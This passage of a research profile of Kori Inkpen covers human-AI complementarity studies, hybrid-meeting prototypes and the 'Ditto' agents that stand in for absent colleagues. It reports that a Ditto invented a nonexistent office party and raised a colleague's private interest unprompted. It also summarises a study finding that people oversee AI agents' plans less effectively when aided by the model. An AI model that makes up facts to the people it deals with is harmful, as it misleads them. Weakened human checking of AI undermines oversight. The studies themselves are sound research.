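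The middling volunteers had the most varied results: 20 improved, two stayed the same and 11 got worse. Six of the eight who had the High TPR version beat the AI, compared with five of 13 with the High TNR version and two of 12 with the balanced one. Average accuracy in the High TPR group rose from 70% to 80%, which was higher than the AI's.

Inkpen and colleagues explain this by the volunteers' own errors. Working alone, volunteers across all groups had identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls. The High TPR version was good at finding stalls, and its false alarms concerned flowing vessels, which the volunteers were good at recognising. They rejected about two-thirds of that version's wrong advice, but only about half of the High TNR version's. With the High TPR version, volunteers caught more stalls (up from 59% to 72%) without getting worse at identifying flowing vessels,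 even though the AI was much worse at that than they were.

### How strong is the case for tuning?

The paper concludes that tuning an AI to complement its users can improve the team's performance, even if the AI's overall accuracy stays the same. The explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of errors, but the evidence is weak. Across all 58 volunteers, tuning had no significant effect on accuracy. Teams averaged 73%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Teams with the High TPR version averaged 77%, but their lead over the other groups could easily be due to chance.

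The effect of tuning was significant only among the middling volunteers (p = .043), and the favourable result comes from eight people. Six of them beat the AI, which required at least 31 correct answers out of 40. Someone whose true accuracy was exactly 75% would do that by luck roughly four times in ten, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. The scores of the 11 people who got worse are not decisive either, because with only 40 videos in each stage, perhaps a quarter of people with a real gain of six points would appear to decline. The weak group's improvement is more reliable, because its members had also scored only 53% in the practice stage.

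The volunteers also didn't seem to understand the AI they were using. Of the 33 who answered the question and whose AI made more errors on one kind of vessel, only nine correctly identified which kind. Most thought it got both kinds wrong equally often, even though they had seen the correct answer after each of 40 videos. If tuning helped, it was probably because people could see for themselves that certain vessels were flowing. The researchers deliberately withheld the AI's accuracy and tuning, which the 2019 guidelines call for disclosing, but they recommend giving users this information in real systems.

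Volunteers who improved with the AI's advice were also more likely to rate its performance above their own. Of the 30 who improved and answered the survey, 16 did so, compared with only one of the 11 who got worse. Trust may have helped people take good advice, but those who did badly without help also had better reason to rate the AI above themselves.

The volunteers' descriptions of how they used the AI suggest another difficulty, which is that two equally skilled people could get quite different results from the same AI. Nineteen said they followed it when unsure, ten used it as a prompt to look again, and five mainly checked the videos it marked as stalled. One of those five said the warning often "helped me catch a stall I missed". The six who ignored the AI were all middling performers, and four of them got worse.

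The paper lists several limitations. Few players were strong, and skill was unevenly spread across the three versions. The recommendation was on screen from the start, so volunteers who agreed with it may have been persuaded by the AI or may have given the same answer without it. The game also presents the task as finding stalls, which may have made people pay more attention to the High TPR version's warnings.

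Inkpen and her coauthors propose choosing or adjusting an AI for the person who will use it. Developers usually tune a system to the task, so that a cancer test misses few cancers, or a tool for criminal courts leads to few innocent people being jailed. They argue that if the user already leans the same way as the AI, the two together may gain little. They suggest tuning the AI for each person, or for groups with similar skill, and updating it as people change.

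Designing an AI to complement its user has difficulties, some of which the paper discusses. Developers often train AI on people's labels, so it may learn people's weaknesses too. An AI that is often wrong about something its user knows well may lose that user's trust. An AI that suits the user can also be wrong for the task. For a doctor who raises too many false alarms, the complementary AI might be one that misses more cancers, which few hospitals would want.

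### Complementarity with stronger models

Researchers have continued to pursue complementarity as AI has improved. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) attributes the idea's appeal to its focus on when collaboration brings a real gain, instead of on improving the AI in isolation. But Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, report that in the vast majority of studies the team does worse than the AI alone. They reached complementarity in two experiments. In one, people estimating house prices had a photograph that the AI lacked, the kind of extra information Tan's team had hoped judges would bring. In the other, people and AI differed in their ability to classify images.

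Results on harder and more varied tasks have been less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a range of questions, including some that required expert knowledge, reading long documents or spotting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and people alone 49.9%. Using each side's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions those were.

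*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) found more room for improvement. The researchers gave 416 people 3,957 items related to overseeing AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but always choosing whichever was right would have given 78.0%. These figures are close to those for COMPAS eight years earlier. However, the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the similarity does not mean people have kept pace with AI in general.

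Shi and colleagues also found no reliable way to choose between the two sources. Across 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures, even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better source. People were a weaker check on the AI when they had its help. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from the model with its ranking hidden. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better on the items Sonnet got right. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the change.

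Neither of the 2026 teams tested Inkpen's proposal about tuning, because neither adjusted the kinds of error the AI made to suit the people using it.

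## What is Inkpen's role now, and with whom does she work?

Company pages from July and August 2026 list Inkpen as a Partner Research Manager at Microsoft Research, where she leads the Future Experiences group. In early 2019 she was a Principal Researcher on the AI team. By December 2025 she led a team called Human-Centered AI Experiences, and the list of project members in Microsoft Research's *Transcendence* gave her title as Senior Principal Research Manager.

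While she led the earlier team, Microsoft Research listed her main research area as using generative AI to help people collaborate across place, time and different forms of communication. This differs from the Stall Catchers study, in which an AI advised one person on one decision. In some of her newer work, an AI takes the place of a colleague.

The researchers, engineers and designers in the Future Experiences group study HCI and human-centred AI by building prototypes, sketching designs and observing people. Microsoft Research's list of the group's projects includes Sonora, which creates relaxing 3D soundscapes from spoken requests, and an effort to let people create shared virtual worlds by describing them aloud. Another project, Transcendence, aims to use AI to "transcend space, time, and modality" and change how people work together, according to Microsoft Research's *Reinventing how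 we work together*. That description could apply to almost any office software, so the systems Inkpen and her colleagues have built are a better guide to their aims.

### A seat at the table

Several of these systems are for hybrid meetings, in which some people share a room and others join by video. Remote participants usually appear in a grid on one screen. People in the room can turn to each other, point or change seats, while remote participants share the view from one camera and have to ask someone in the room to move it. In Inkpen's 2013 study, some relatives watching from home wanted to control the camera themselves.

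In 2023, John Tang, Inkpen and eight colleagues tried one solution, a system called *Perspectives* that removed each person's background and seated everyone in a single virtual room. Each person had their own consistent view of the others. The team compared it with three commercial layouts and reported more natural interaction, a strong sense of being together and less mental effort. However, remote participants never saw the real room.

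Hybridge, the team's next system, still uses the real room. It places three "digital seats" among the chairs around the table, each a 27-inch screen with a camera and speakers. A remote person picks a free seat, appears on its screen and sees the room from that position. The team built two interfaces for the remote person, one based on a digital twin, a 3D model of the room.

| | 2D interface | 3D interface |
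|---|---|---|
| Choosing a seat | Click on a small map | Click on the map, or look around the 3D room and click on a screen |
| View from the seat | Fixed | The user can pan left and right |
| Changing seats | The view jumps | The view moves smoothly to the new seat |

In *Comparing the Agency of Hybrid Meeting Remote Users in 2D and 3D* (Spittle, Panda and colleagues, 2024), 24 people tried both interfaces. Each joined a meeting remotely with three people working with the researchers, two of them in the meeting room and one also remote. The group had five minutes to choose, from a list of 11 items, three that would help them survive in a desert or on the Moon. The participant then rated the interface, and the group did the task for the other setting with the other interface.

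Technical problems spoiled one session. Of the other 23 participants, 20 preferred the 3D interface. They also rated it significantly higher for sense of control, ease of following what was happening, and feeling physically present. Many praised the ability to pan. One said it gave "a single continuous perspective", while another found it abrupt to look through a second seat's camera in the 2D version.

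The comparison does not establish that the third dimension was responsible for the preference, because the 3D version also had panning, which the 2D version lacked. A flat interface with a movable camera might have done nearly as well. The preference is still useful for the team's immediate purpose of choosing which prototype to develop.

Participants also had problems with the 3D version. Eleven were frustrated that they could not always follow the meeting, and one had to keep turning the view back and forth. The sound did not come from the speaker's direction, so some people watched for moving lips to tell who was talking. People in the room could not tell where a remote attendee was looking, because the attendee's screen stayed still when they looked around. One participant compared a remote attendee to "a ghost in the room" and found this intimidating. Spittle and colleagues suggested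 screens that turn, or arrows showing where the remote person is looking.

### Hybridge against the ordinary grid

The team developed the 3D version further and added the people in the room to the map, which had previously shown only the remote ones. *Hybridge* (Panda, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compares this version, also called Hybridge, with the usual grid. Twelve groups of four did survival tasks, first in person and then with the grid and Hybridge, in an order that varied between groups.

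Remote participants felt more in control with Hybridge than with the grid. They also felt more physically present in the room and had a stronger sense of being with the others, and conversation flowed better. Remote participants reported less control than people in the room when they used the grid. The researchers found no such difference with Hybridge, although a study of 48 people could miss a small one.

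Hybridge was no better than the grid for following what was happening. This is surprising because making that easier was one of the clearest advantages of the 3D interface over the 2D one. The reason may be that the grid shows everyone at once, and several participants in the earlier study had missed being able to see the whole group.

According to Panda and colleagues, makers of meeting software usually give everyone much the same interface because they assume people understand each other best when they see the same thing. The team argues that this preserves the disadvantage of being remote, because people in the room already have much that the software does not provide. Hybridge therefore gives remote people abilities that nobody in the room has, such as looking down on the table from above.

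Hybridge works best for small meetings, since each remote person needs a screen at the table and someone has to set up the room. The equipment is ordinary, though, and remote people need only a computer. Some participants in the first study wanted to be able to switch between Hybridge and the grid, depending on the meeting.

### A colleague on the wall

Hybridge can help only people who are free to attend a meeting. In 2024 Joanne Leong, Inkpen and four colleagues proposed the Ditto, an AI agent that takes part in meetings on behalf of someone who can't attend. It looks and sounds like that person and has some of their knowledge.

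In *IRL Dittos* (2025), Lee, Junuzovic, Inkpen and four colleagues put a Ditto in an office hallway for two hours a day over four days. It represented an intern and appeared as a life-size projection of the intern's head and torso beside a desk with books. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated its replies, and other software converted them to speech in a copy of the intern's voice and matched the lips to the words.

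An encounter went as follows:

1. The Ditto appeared to be reading a book. When someone approached, a camera measured how far away they were and which way they were facing.
2. Six colleagues wore tags that identified them. For these six, the model had notes on how they knew the intern and what to talk about. One note told it to wish a colleague luck with her conference paper.
3. The model judged from this information whether the person wanted to talk. If so, the Ditto started a conversation.
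4. After several exchanges, it asked whether the person had time to continue.
5. The system saved a summary, so the Ditto could refer to the conversation the next time they met.

Twenty-one people interacted with the Ditto. The team interviewed the intern, the six colleagues with tags and six passers-by.

The intern's friends were generally the most positive. One liked how the Ditto waved and asked about recent social media posts, and arranged through it to meet the intern at a café. Other people were unsure whether they were dealing with the intern or a machine. A colleague who knew the intern only from work meetings found the Ditto rude and asked whether to "blame the IRL Ditto for being rude" or whether the intern was like that. Two passers-by who had never met the intern blamed the technology for their difficulties and thought no less of the intern.

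The Ditto often mistook a pause for the end of a turn and interrupted, which was especially hard on a participant with a speech impairment. It also mentioned a nonexistent office birthday party and needlessly corrected someone's pronunciation of a name. One colleague was surprised when it brought up their interest in ships, which the intern had learned about indirectly. A person might have known not to mention it, or explained where they had heard it.

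Lee and colleagues conclude that the Ditto often strengthened existing relationships, and that its effect depended heavily on how well people already knew the Source. The evidence for the first claim is thin, because it consists of what a few people said after four days with a novelty, and the team did not compare the Ditto with something simpler, such as a recorded message from the intern. The second claim is plausible, but the groups overlap. A participant quoted among those "unacquainted with the Source" is listed elsewhere in the paper as the intern's friend, and was also unsure how to treat the Ditto.

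The study is more convincing about what can go wrong. Lee and colleagues attributed some of the timing problems to their technology, which could not process a conversation continuously. Faster models may fix the interruptions, but it will still be unclear who is responsible when a Ditto is rude. Participants suggested a visible watermark to show that a Ditto is an automated stand-in. Microsoft's 2019 guidelines had left out a similar rule for bots.

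### Agents that act for people

In the hallway study, the Ditto's summaries helped it remember people, but the team only proposed reporting back to the Source for future versions. Without a report, the intern might never have heard about the plan to meet at the café. In April 2026, Inkpen and five colleagues made reporting back part of the definition of a Ditto. *Dittos* (Cutrell et al., 2026) describes an agent that both imitates a person and tells that person what happened, so that the human relationship can continue to develop.

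Their CHI workshop paper describes four problems: how a likeness creates a sense of presence, how people come to trust an AI that speaks in someone's voice, how the person it represents stays properly informed, and how designers can anticipate and reduce ethical risks. These problems concern one kind of agent, and the abstract states no position on AI regulation or on AI safety in general.

A second paper for the CHI workshops makes a bolder claim. Hernandez, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *The SURE Framework*, with Inkpen as the last of eight authors, argue that AI agents lack social intelligence more than reasoning ability, and that this is the main obstacle to their becoming real collaborators. The framework divides social intelligence into four processes:

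- **Sense** the user's mental and emotional state, for example from physical signals.
- **Understand** what the user believes and intends.
- **Remember** the user's preferences and earlier conversations.
- **Engage** at the right moment and in the right tone.

The hallway study offers some support. The Ditto's interruptions were failures to sense and engage, and the remark about ships showed that an agent needs to understand what the other person expects it to know, as well as remember facts. But the birthday party was made up, and better social skills would not have prevented that error. For an agent that writes software or checks accounts, factual errors may matter more than tone. The paper is a research proposal, so its claim that social intelligence is the "primary bottleneck" still needs testing.

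Inkpen is also a member of MSR Synth, a project on these questions. The project builds agents and studies them in everyday social and work settings. Its aims, as listed in Microsoft Research's *MSR Synth*, include finding the "ethical boundaries" for AI that represents people or acts for them.

### The people she works with

Tang and Sasa Junuzovic have been Inkpen's most frequent collaborators in this work. Both co-wrote the *Perspectives* paper, the two Hybridge papers, the Ditto papers of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the SURE paper. Ed Cutrell also co-wrote all three Ditto papers and the SURE paper.

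Andy Wilson worked on *Perspectives*, Hybridge and SURE. According to Microsoft Research, he is also a Partner Research Manager and, with Inkpen, a member of Transcendence. Abigail Sellen, Sean Rintel and Bill Buxton worked on both meeting systems, *Perspectives* and Hybridge. Sellen is a vice president and distinguished scientist at Microsoft's lab in Cambridge, England. Payod Panda, a design engineering researcher also in Cambridge, co-led the first Hybridge paper with Becky Spittle of Birmingham City University and was first author of the second.

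Tang and Cutrell were listed as members of Transcendence in December 2025 but not in August 2026. Microsoft Research's *Infusing AI with social intelligence* lists Inkpen, Junuzovic, Martez Mott, Denae Ford Robinson and Javier Hernandez among the members of MSR Synth. All five worked on the SURE paper.

Outside the company, Inkpen has served the HCI conferences CHI, CSCW, GROUP (computing for groups) and UIST (user interface technology). She also still works with Joanna McGrenere, a colleague from her doctoral years who helped her run the 1996 study of children taking turns with a mouse. Microsoft Research lists an October 2025 paper by Inkpen, McGrenere, Tang, Cutrell and two other researchers.
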